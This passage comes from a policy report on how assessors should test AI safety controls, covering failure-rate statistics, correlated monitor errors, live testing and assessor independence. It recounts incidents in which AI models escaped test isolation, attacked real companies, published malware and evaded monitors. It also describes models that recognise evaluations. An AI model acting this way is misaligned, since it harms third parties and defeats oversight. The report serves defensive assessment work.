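Critics say safety cases invite confirmation bias. The writer knows the conclusion in advance and looks for evidence to support it, and a long, orderly document can make that conclusion look better supported than it is. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed an aircraft with so many years of service was safe anyway.

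Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's August 2026 report in places concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. The report also considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz thinks that dealing with dangers the company thought of itself is weak evidence about a danger nobody expected. Anthropic had Claude review a draft, and The Next Web reports that the model judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair and published the report without addressing it in more detail. But the company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A careful company can therefore partly resist the bias.

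One reply is to require the assessor to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For the approval gate, an unapproved command in the breakers' logs would contradict the claim. If the logs' clocks differed by an hour, comparing the logs would be less reliable. If the outside tester had worked with last year's model, the test could be sound and still not support a claim about the current one.

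Anthropic has tried something close to this. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside reviews by an internal team and METR. Anthropic (2025) gave both reviewers the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. Otherwise, a company could hide a defeater by calling it confidential. For the August 2026 report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review but did not.

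An assessor could meet a duty to search for defeaters by spending ten minutes on it and reporting that none turned up. To prevent this, the Annex could set a minimum number of days for the search and require the assessor to list every doubt considered, with the reason for dismissing it or a note that it remains open. If an open doubt could change the result, the assessor should not mark the criterion as met. The 2027 pilots could also test how well assessors find defeaters by giving them safety cases with deliberate flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find.

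## How much testing is enough for rare failures

The safety case for the approval gate relied partly on a weekly automatic trial. A gate that failed one trial in twenty would still pass all 52 trials in a year about 7% of the time. To rule out rarer failures, the assessor needs many more trials.

### The bound from trials without failure

Suppose a control fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. The assessor finds the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

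(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate above which n straight passes would happen less than 5% of the time. For more than about 30 trials, this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | about 5% |
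| 299 | about 1% |
| 2,995 | about 0.1% |
| 29,956 | about 0.01% |

If a utility drills its hard stop once a month and the stop passes every drill for a year, it could still fail 22% of the time. Weekly drills would reach 59 results in about fourteen months, but 299 would take nearly six years. Testing the mechanism automatically on a test breaker every night would produce 299 results in ten months, although those trials would leave out the person who has to press the button.

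Whether a 5% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the utility needs the stop. Using the earlier figures, the agent acts on a dangerously false reading once in five years, and one in five of the resulting blackouts lasts three days. If staff always pressed the button in time, a stop that failed 5% of the time would allow one three-day blackout every 500 years (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year). Running 59 drills would be reasonable for that level of protection.

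An approval gate that handles a million actions a year needs more testing. After 29,956 passes, its failure rate could still be 0.01%, or 100 failures a year. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a year takes about three million passes. This is feasible for the gate's own code, because software that runs ten trials a second could finish in three and a half days.

The utility may not need so many trials, because most actions are harmless whether or not the gate works. If only 200 of the million actions are ones the gate should hold, a failure rate of 0.01% on those actions means 0.02 failures a year, or one every fifty years. All the trials would then have to use actions the gate should hold. A threshold should therefore be set per demand, meaning each time the control has to act, and the company should state how many demands it expects.

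No operator can judge three million test commands. In the earlier test of 40 unsafe commands, an operator team could approve two and still pass. With two errors in 40, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 15%, three times the rate the test was supposed to confirm.

The bound also holds only if the assessor sees every trial. A stop that fails 5% of the time has an even chance of producing at least one clean series of 59 if the utility can start again 14 times and submit the best series.

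### How attackers and updates break the assumptions

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions resemble those in use, and the system does not change. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets similar conditions for statistical tests of protection software. Under the guide, testers should draw cases at random, in proportion to how often they would arise in operation. Every test should begin with the system in the same state and in the configuration the plant uses.

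Repeated trials are not always independent. Pressing the stop button 59 times in one afternoon mostly tests one network link under that afternoon's conditions. An attacker learns from each refusal, so the thousandth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. A model update can make a thousand copies fail for the same reason, so a day without failure at a thousand sites is not a thousand independent trials.

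A failure rate measured in testing applies only to use under similar conditions. If a filter lets through one harmful request in a million, a tester who draws 29,956 requests at random has about a 3% chance of finding one that gets through. An attacker who finds one can use it every time. An update can also change the conditions without changing the control. For example, a new model might divide a large switching operation among several accounts, which the old model never did, and the gate might count each account separately and miss the total.

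Combining drill results assumes that the system doesn't change between drills. If the provider updates the model every month and the utility drills once a week, each version gets about four drills. Four passes leave an upper limit of 53% on the chance of failure. Nor can the utility simply add the results for earlier versions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this point about bug fixes, arguing that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size and that the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without a failure. An attacker can change the system too, perhaps by planting an instruction in the agent's memory that takes effect weeks later.

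A stop mechanism that shares no software with the agent avoids part of this problem. A model update doesn't change the mechanism, so earlier trials of it still count, but earlier trials of how the agent behaves during a stop no longer do.

### Layers that fail together

Establishing a very low failure rate takes many trials, so designers often combine controls and multiply their failure rates. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time would fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent (0.01 × 0.01). An assessor could then test each layer with 299 trials instead of the pair with 29,956.

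Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a false sensor reading. The shared cause defeats both layers 0.1% of the time, and the remaining failures coincide by chance 0.0081% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). In total, both layers fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as independent layers would. Like the third approver, a third layer with the same weakness would add almost no protection. Halving the share of failures with a common cause, however, would reduce the total to about 0.06%.

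An AI model that monitors another is also a second layer, and the two may have learned from much of the same data. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models are wrong together from their separate error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one study, 15 open models judged true and false claims from five datasets. With one method of reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the average error correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. If an agent and its monitor each erred 1% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, both would err together about 0.37% of the time. The monitor would miss about 37% of the agent's errors, despite its overall error rate of 1%.

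That calculation extrapolates from an experiment in which the models made many more errors, and the correlation may differ when errors are rare. The models also judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when models judge each other's work.

Choosing a monitor from another model family hardly helped. With the same method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from one family and 8.9% when they came from two. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models' individual accuracy mattered more, so a utility should consider a monitor's miss rate before its manufacturer.

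Better models may not solve the problem, because they could make each layer more reliable but the layers less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among models that are individually accurate, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

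An assessor can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite. For the grid, these might be "opening breaker 7 is safe" and "opening breaker 7 is unsafe". If both models accept both statements, they share an error whichever statement is true. Counting these cases gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because without the right answers the assessor can't tell two models that both accept only the false statement from two that both accept only the true one.

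### Why nobody can test for ultra-high reliability

Aerospace engineers ran into these limits decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

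Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the usual practice of testing software, fixing each bug and predicting reliability from the trend. They extended the trends for six programs until the predicted failure rate was low enough. Finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Using several programs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in a million runs, the system runs every second, and it fails if at least two versions fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as about 1%. To find out which figure is closer, a tester has to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures that were impractical to observe.

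There is evidence that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too. The same applies to an AI agent and its monitor.

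Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if an observer begins with no information about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer can conclude after the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failure only if they already had good reason to believe so. A careful development process provides some reason to believe this, but rarely enough.

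Computers have become much faster since then, so three million trials are no longer remarkable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that large simulated tests are now feasible but point out that the test software might not reproduce real conditions, and that the "oracle", which decides whether each result is correct, might be wrong. The oracle for the approval gate only has to count breakers, but one for a chemistry agent would have to recognise every dangerous synthesis, which is much of the problem that the agent's safeguards are supposed to solve.

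### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, groups reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for controls that act on demand, such as a hard stop, and another for controls that work continuously. The table adds how much failure-free evidence is needed to show with 95% confidence that a control meets the least demanding end of each level's target range.

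| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Passes needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Several copies of a system can share the running time if they are independent. Passing the trials isn't enough to achieve a safety integrity level (SIL), because IEC 61508 also has requirements for the hardware and the development process. Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed in 2011 about how much reliability its recommended practices establish. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 in one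 part, but states in another that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The standard's next edition won't settle how much testing is enough for AI. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new scope clarifies how the standard treats AI, but the related requirements cover only the analysis of hazards and risks, and the text refers readers to outside guidance for the rest.

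For nuclear plants, ONR treats a failure rate of 0.01% per demand as the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. When that claim relies on statistical testing, ONR expects about 46,000 tests without a failure, because it wants 99% confidence rather than 95%. It accepts that a lower rate may become justifiable if software engineering improves.

ONR is just as cautious about combining systems, and regards the independence of two complex computer systems as "an open question" despite years of research. The Sizewell B reactor needed a combined failure rate of one in ten million, typically one in a thousand from the primary protection system and one in ten thousand from the secondary. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR also warns inspectors about combining small claims for several low-integrity systems, and would normally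 accept a claimed failure rate no lower than 10% for all of them together. By that rule, a utility with a prompt filter, a monitoring model and an anomaly alarm, none of them built to a high standard, could claim at most that together they stop nine dangerous actions in ten, even if multiplying their separate failure rates gives a much lower figure.

### Estimating failures that testers have not seen

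With AI models, unlike the software of 1993, a tester can often measure how close the model came to a harmful answer, even when it gave a safe one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these measurements to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

The researchers first estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much larger. The researchers take the ten highest, fit a line to how they rise as the number of queries grows, and extend it. From 1,000 queries, they can estimate the highest elicitation probability among 100,000. Their misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all misuse settings, the method underestimated the worst query's risk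 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

The risk from many queries can be high even if the risk from each one is low. If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

A factor of ten matters a great deal for a pass mark, so a standard with a limit of 0.01% might require a forecast below 0.001%, though some forecasts would still be too low. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, so the method has the same weakness as the zero-failure bound. It would work better for the grid agent's own decisions than for the approval gate, which either holds a command or doesn't, with no measure of a near miss.

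Other methods concentrate testing where failure looks likely. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes software that periodically drops unpromising partial answers and generates more continuations of those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. The software then corrects for this oversampling when it calculates the event's probability. This was more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, but it requires access to the model's internal signals, which a utility's assessor usually can't see.

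These methods also need testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still gives a usable score when a method estimates the risk at exactly zero. The Annex could accept methods based on how they score under such a rule, using failures common enough for their true rate to be measured. A method that scores well on those failures might not work for much rarer ones.

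### Thresholds that a standard could defend

For a hard stop, a standard could reasonably set a maximum failure rate of 5% per demand, based on 59 passes spread over different shifts and network conditions, or 1% if the mechanism allows automatic trials. For a simple software gate, 0.01% is defensible with about 30,000 automatic trials, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. Both sets of trials have to start again whenever someone changes the mechanism. The Annex should adopt ONR's figure as a floor and accept no claims of lower rates for a single software control.

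Human approval deserves less credit. Even if reviewers make 40 correct decisions out of 40, the upper limit on their error rate is still about 7%. A limit of 10% is realistic, since 29 correct decisions out of 29 would support it.

Companies should be allowed to multiply the failure rates of two layers only if they can explain why the layers don't share a sensor, a model, an update or a power supply. Otherwise the assessor could assume that a tenth of failures are common to both. That figure is a convention rather than a measurement, and the true share may well be higher for two AI models.

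No feasible test can support a claim that a filter stops 99.99% of attacks by people who adapt to it, or that a continuously running agent fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours. A utility also cannot confirm by observation that its grid agent causes a three-day blackout only once in a thousand years, because that would take about 3,000 years of operation without one. A thousand utilities could accumulate that much operating time in three years, but if they all ran the same model, one bad update could affect all of them. The once-in-a-thousand-years figure can still help a utility compare designs if the assessor reports it as a calculation based on estimates of its components.

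If a scenario requires more assurance than tests can provide, it is better to change the system so that less depends on the software, as Littlewood and Strigini suggested. The grid's interlock is an example. It has so few parts that an engineer can examine all of them, and model updates don't affect it.

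## Testing controls in live systems

A utility that wants 30,000 trials of its approval gate will run most of them on a test copy to avoid sending that many bad commands to a working grid. The results apply to the live gate only if the copy matches it in the ways that affect test outcomes.

### What a test copy leaves out

Permissions are often the first difference between the test and live systems. Engineers tend to set up a test account from a written list of what the agent should be able to do, while the live account has gained extra rights over the years. Somebody may have given the live account a maintenance connection during a storm and never removed it. The assessor can export both sets of permissions and compare them in an afternoon.

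The tools around the copy are also simpler. A simulated substation responds promptly and in the right format, whereas a real one may be forty years old and share a network with other companies' software and other agents. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that outside researchers found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a little-known German wiki, where the agents had been sharing answers during a web research task. A test of one agent in a closed copy could not have revealed this, because the copy would have contained neither the wiki nor the other agents.

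Workload matters because some software lets a request through when a check takes too long, so a gate that works at ten commands a minute may fail at 600. Human reviewers also get tired. During a test they are alert and expect to find errors, but an operator at five in the morning may have approved hundreds of harmless commands since last seeing a bad one.

Finally, the live system keeps changing. If the utility makes three changes a week and refreshes the copy every quarter, the copy can be 39 changes behind. Copies are still the right place for tests that are too dangerous to run on the grid, such as feeding the agent false readings for the whole region.

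### Models that recognise a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates whether a model recognises a test from whether that changes its behaviour, and criticises Anthropic for answering only part of the second question. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal activity appeared to connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

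An assessor needs to know how much an agent's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent exceeds its limits in 0.5% of runs that look like tests and in 2% of runs that look real. A test that the agent recognised would understate the problem fourfold. Measuring the difference requires test runs that look real, which are hard to build. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely) had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that developers also use models to debug the tests used on those same models.

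Controls that don't rely on the model's cooperation largely avoid the problem. A gate that counts breakers will hold the third command whether or not the agent believes it is being tested. Recognizing a test matters for criteria about the agent's own conduct, and for monitors that have to interpret that conduct.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often did this and gave invalid reasons for it. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model mentions in its reasoning that it is in one. This is sensible because the model reasoned the same way when the targets were real.

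### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found when it searched its test runs in July. Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each one, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as an exercise. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but there was, because the exercises, which an outside partner had built, were misconfigured.

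In a separate incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal while carrying out an ordinary request to research medical spending.

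| Incident | What happened | Control missing or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Isolation from the internet; a list of permitted targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | Isolation; approval before publishing anything |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Isolation; real-time monitoring |
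| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon an impossible task, failed, and broke into a third party's machine | Isolation; the command for ending the task |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Sent malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to get it accepted | Limits on the use of internet access; real-time monitoring |
| OpenAI agent in Australia | Retrieved non-public data from a government portal | Limits on actions at outside sites; prompt detection and notification |

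Isolation failed in all four of Anthropic's cases, and neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped. Checking the paths takes little effort. A script inside the environment tries to reach an outside address that the tester owns, and the exercise starts only if the attempt fails. The script should then repeat the attempt throughout the exercise, because these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

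The Opus 4.6 case is the most useful for designing a hard stop. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but an error in the test software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. According to Muncaster, the run ended only when the model had used up its token budget, its allowance of text to read and write. By then, the model had entered someone else's machine and read a person's private information. Anthropic's first search missed this incident, so the answer to the congressional question about further cases was that at least one existed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

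In Australia, the delays in reporting were as serious as the breach. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 29 days after that. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. A company could test its notification procedure at almost no risk by sending each outside contact a report marked as a test and timing the reply.

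All the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about how well those safeguards work in products. Anthropic later concluded that the cyber filters on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three July cases. However, a newer monitor that checks a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. METR's outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 also found gaps in coverage.

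AISI's December research gives another reason not to rely on monitoring alone. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes simulations in which a monitor checked a model's actions but didn't read its reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). An assessor who saw only one of these percentages could misread it. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

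A standard also should not count the agent's own judgement as containment. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after experiments in which clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour. The research model did stop after concluding that its target was real, but it continued in most replays. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped without prompting only 2% of the time in replays of the AISI incident that began midway through the attack or later. The software project escaped harm because its human maintainer rejected the code.

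UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), also from UK AISI, adds the principle that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The Annex should require this for any test involving a capable agent, and have the assessor check the containment first.

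### How banks test live systems

Banks already let outsiders attack their live systems under supervision. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which hired specialists imitate the criminals or state hackers most likely to attack each firm. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks published in 2018 and later aligned with DORA, describes how to run the tests.

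The firm proposes the scope and the authority must approve it. Under DORA, each test covers several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, such as payments, and uses the live systems behind them, including systems that suppliers run. A threat intelligence provider then studies who might attack the firm and how. The firm chooses at least three scenarios from this work, and the testers have at least twelve weeks to carry them out.

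The few people who know about the test include a small "control team" inside the firm, the authority's test managers, the intelligence provider and the testers. The staff who defend the firm's systems are not told, so the test also measures their response. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the defenders learn what they missed.

Several rules limit the damage a test can do. The firm must assess the risks in advance, and the testers need experience, references and insurance. They may not destroy equipment or make uncontrolled changes to data, and the control team can suspend the test if it endangers the firm or its customers. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access they failed to gain themselves, so that the test also covers the defences further in.

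Firms repeat the exercise at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval. After each test, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, mainly so that authorities in other countries will recognise the test. A bank whose defences failed can receive the same attestation as one that caught the testers at once, provided that both followed the procedure and agreed a plan for repairs.

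### Which rules suit AI agents

The rule on scope would transfer easily to the grid. A utility could propose a list of functions to test, drawn from its catastrophic scenarios, and someone outside the utility would approve it, making it harder to omit an awkward maintenance connection. The control team would transfer too, but it should include someone who can take control of the breakers.

An agent that can read the staff's email and calendars may learn about a drill in advance, for example from an entry in the shift manager's calendar. The control team should therefore plan the test on a system that the agent can't read.

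Leg-ups would be even more valuable here than they are in banking. With a leg-up, the assessor can assume the input filter has failed and test the approval gate directly, without waiting for someone to get past the filter. This produces separate evidence about each layer, including layers that a good filter would normally keep testers from reaching.

DORA also permits pooled tests, in which a supplier arranges one test for several of its customers. A model provider with thousands of customers could hardly let each of them attack its filters separately. One pooled test could cover the filters and the provider's hard stop, while each customer would still have to test its own permissions and approval steps. DORA's three-year interval between tests is far too long for a model that changes every month, so the timing of retests should depend on changes to the system.

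The biggest difference is the attacker. A bank's testers understand the scope, have signed a contract and will stop when someone phones them. An AI agent offers none of these assurances. Sophos, a security company, concludes from Anthropic's incidents that permission to attack one target does not limit where an agent goes. Nobody should therefore instruct a capable agent to misbehave on a live system. Instead, a person or a fixed script can use the agent's account to send the commands a faulty agent might send. If the gate holds them, it will probably hold the same commands from the agent. This test won't show whether the agent would ever send such commands, or whether it would find a route the script doesn't cover. An isolated copy of the system is the place to investigate both questions.

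### Safer ways to test in production

Assessors can test a control with a bad command that would do no harm if it got through. The grid's script could send its command to a test breaker that supplies nobody, and an office agent's account could request a payment to an account the assessor owns. The action must still cross the threshold that triggers the control. If payments above $10,000 need approval, a request for $1 wouldn't trigger the control, so the assessor has to request $10,001 and return the money if it arrives.

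Each test action needs a mark so that staff can reverse it and leave it out of their records, but the control under test must not be able to read the mark. Otherwise, the control could work only during tests, like the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The control team can keep a list of the test commands, and a separate device beyond the gate can intercept any that get through. A gate that holds back one command to a test breaker may still not hold back twenty commands to real ones.

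Releasing a new version in stages turns ordinary use into a test. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", where the system records its commands but doesn't carry them out. This is safe but becomes less realistic over time. A power grid, for example, responds to the operators' actions, not to those the new agent would have taken. The provider then gives real control to a small share of copies. Suppose 1% of a million office agents receive the update, each takes 100 actions a day, and a fault affects one action in 100,000. The provider will see about ten faults on the first day. A company with a single agent would wait nearly three years to see one, so it depends on the provider to share the first group's results.

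The test group has to resemble the rest of the users. If it consists of small offices that volunteered, the results provide little evidence of how a control would work in a power grid. Testing on one group also won't reveal faults that appear only when most copies have changed, like the one that led two neighbouring utilities to cut power on the same evening.

It makes sense to schedule the first drill, so that engineers can find out whether the stop itself causes trouble while everyone is watching and the old system is ready to take over. Unannounced drills follow once the mechanism is known to be safe. If a handover takes two minutes when staff expect it and eleven when they don't, they probably spend most of the extra nine minutes noticing the fault and deciding to act, which a faster stop button would not shorten. The control team needs a code word that means a real emergency has begun.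 It will also want to avoid drills on the coldest evenings, when demand peaks and mistakes do the most harm, so even a good series of drills won't test the system under those conditions.

Airports have a well-established way to test human reviewers. Their scanners occasionally add an image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. A utility could test its operators in the same way, by placing unsafe commands in their queue and blocking any they approve. How often these cases appear greatly affects the share that reviewers miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers searching pictures for targets missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

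The draft criterion for the grid, with 40 unsafe and 40 safe commands, would therefore overstate how well operators catch unsafe commands if they saw all 80 together. Mixing the 40 unsafe commands into the roughly 400 real ones that operators review in a year would reduce the unsafe share from half to one in eleven. That is still far higher than in normal operation, so the true miss rate may be higher than the measured one. The unsafe commands should appear at different hours, including the end of night shifts.

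Operators should know that the utility plants test cases, but not which cases are tests. They might approve a real threat because they take it for another test, so the utility has to make clear that approving a test case counts as an error. Planting cases may also keep operators more alert. This is a benefit if the practice is permanent, but if it ends when the assessor leaves, the result will overstate how well the operators perform afterwards.

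### When to stop a test

The control team should write the stopping rules before the test starts, and anyone on the team should be able to apply them alone. Given the Opus 4.6 case, the assessor should also try out the stopping mechanism beforehand and set a time limit that a separate mechanism enforces.

| Test | Stop when | What stopping leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Marked harmless actions | One gets past the gate | Whether a later safeguard would have caught it |
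| Commands from the agent's account | The time runs out, or any command reaches a system outside the scope | What a more patient attacker would have achieved |
| Staged rollout | The new version's error rate is double the old one's | Whether other faults appear only at full scale |
| Unannounced drill | A real alarm sounds, or spare generating capacity falls below a set reserve | Whether staff could manage in a real shortage |
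| Planted cases | Real requests wait more than five minutes | How well reviewers judge when they are busiest |

Stopping rules prevent live tests from covering the conditions that most resemble a disaster. This gap is unavoidable, but assessors should include it in their results. For example, an assessor could report that staff took over within three minutes in every completed drill, and that no drill took place with less than 10% spare capacity.

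Companies could also abuse the rules by abandoning tests that are going badly. Suppose a utility abandons four of its twelve drills because the handover is slow, then reports that it passed all eight of the others, when its true record is eight out of twelve. An abandoned test should count against the control unless the log shows a cause outside the test, such as a storm warning, with a timestamp from before the trouble began. If the cause was genuine, the utility should repeat the drill, and until then the assessor should record that part of the criterion as untested.

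## Who may assess, and what independence requires

An assessor of live controls has to make many judgement calls, such as whether a storm warning justified abandoning a drill. If the utility can hire a different firm next year, the assessor has a reason to accept the excuse. Standards usually deal with this by requiring an "independent" assessor, but a firm can be independent in some ways and not in others.

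### Six parts of independence

| Part | What can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A model provider owns part of the assessment firm | Shareholdings and loans, including those of parent companies |
| Payment | The firm can't afford to lose the client | The client's share of the firm's income; any fee that depends on the result |
| Choice of assessor | The utility picks the most lenient firm | Who made the appointment, and which firms the utility approached first |
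| Prior design work | The firm tests an approval gate it helped to build | Contracts and invoices from the past three years |
| Control of scope | The utility leaves out an awkward maintenance connection | A list of everything the assessor asked to test but could not |
| Freedom to publish | The utility suppresses a failure | The confidentiality and termination clauses in the contract |

Nearly every assessor charges for its work, so a rule on payment needs a threshold. A firm that earns $1.2 million of its $4 million income from one model provider would probably have to dismiss staff if it lost that client. The same loss would hardly affect a large accountancy firm, but it might affect the partner in charge of the account. The Annex should therefore apply the threshold to the team that does the work as well as to the firm.

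Freedom to publish also needs limits, because a detailed account of how to bypass a grid's approval gate would help an attacker. The contract could let the utility remove such details but give it no influence over the verdict. Someone outside the utility should read the removed passages, as Anthropic's outside reviewers did for its pilot sabotage report.

An assessor needs competence and access to the system as well as independence. An engineer who built a utility's control room knows where to look but would be checking their own work. A retired judge might be impossible to influence but not know how to send a test command. A university group could be independent and skilled but learn little if the utility showed it only a slide presentation.

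Competence and independence can conflict. The people who understand a provider's models best have often worked for that provider, so a ban on former employees would shrink an already small pool of assessors. A waiting period of perhaps two years would exclude fewer of these people, and a colleague with no ties to the provider could review their conclusions.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

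Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide experimental evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Audit firms needed a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

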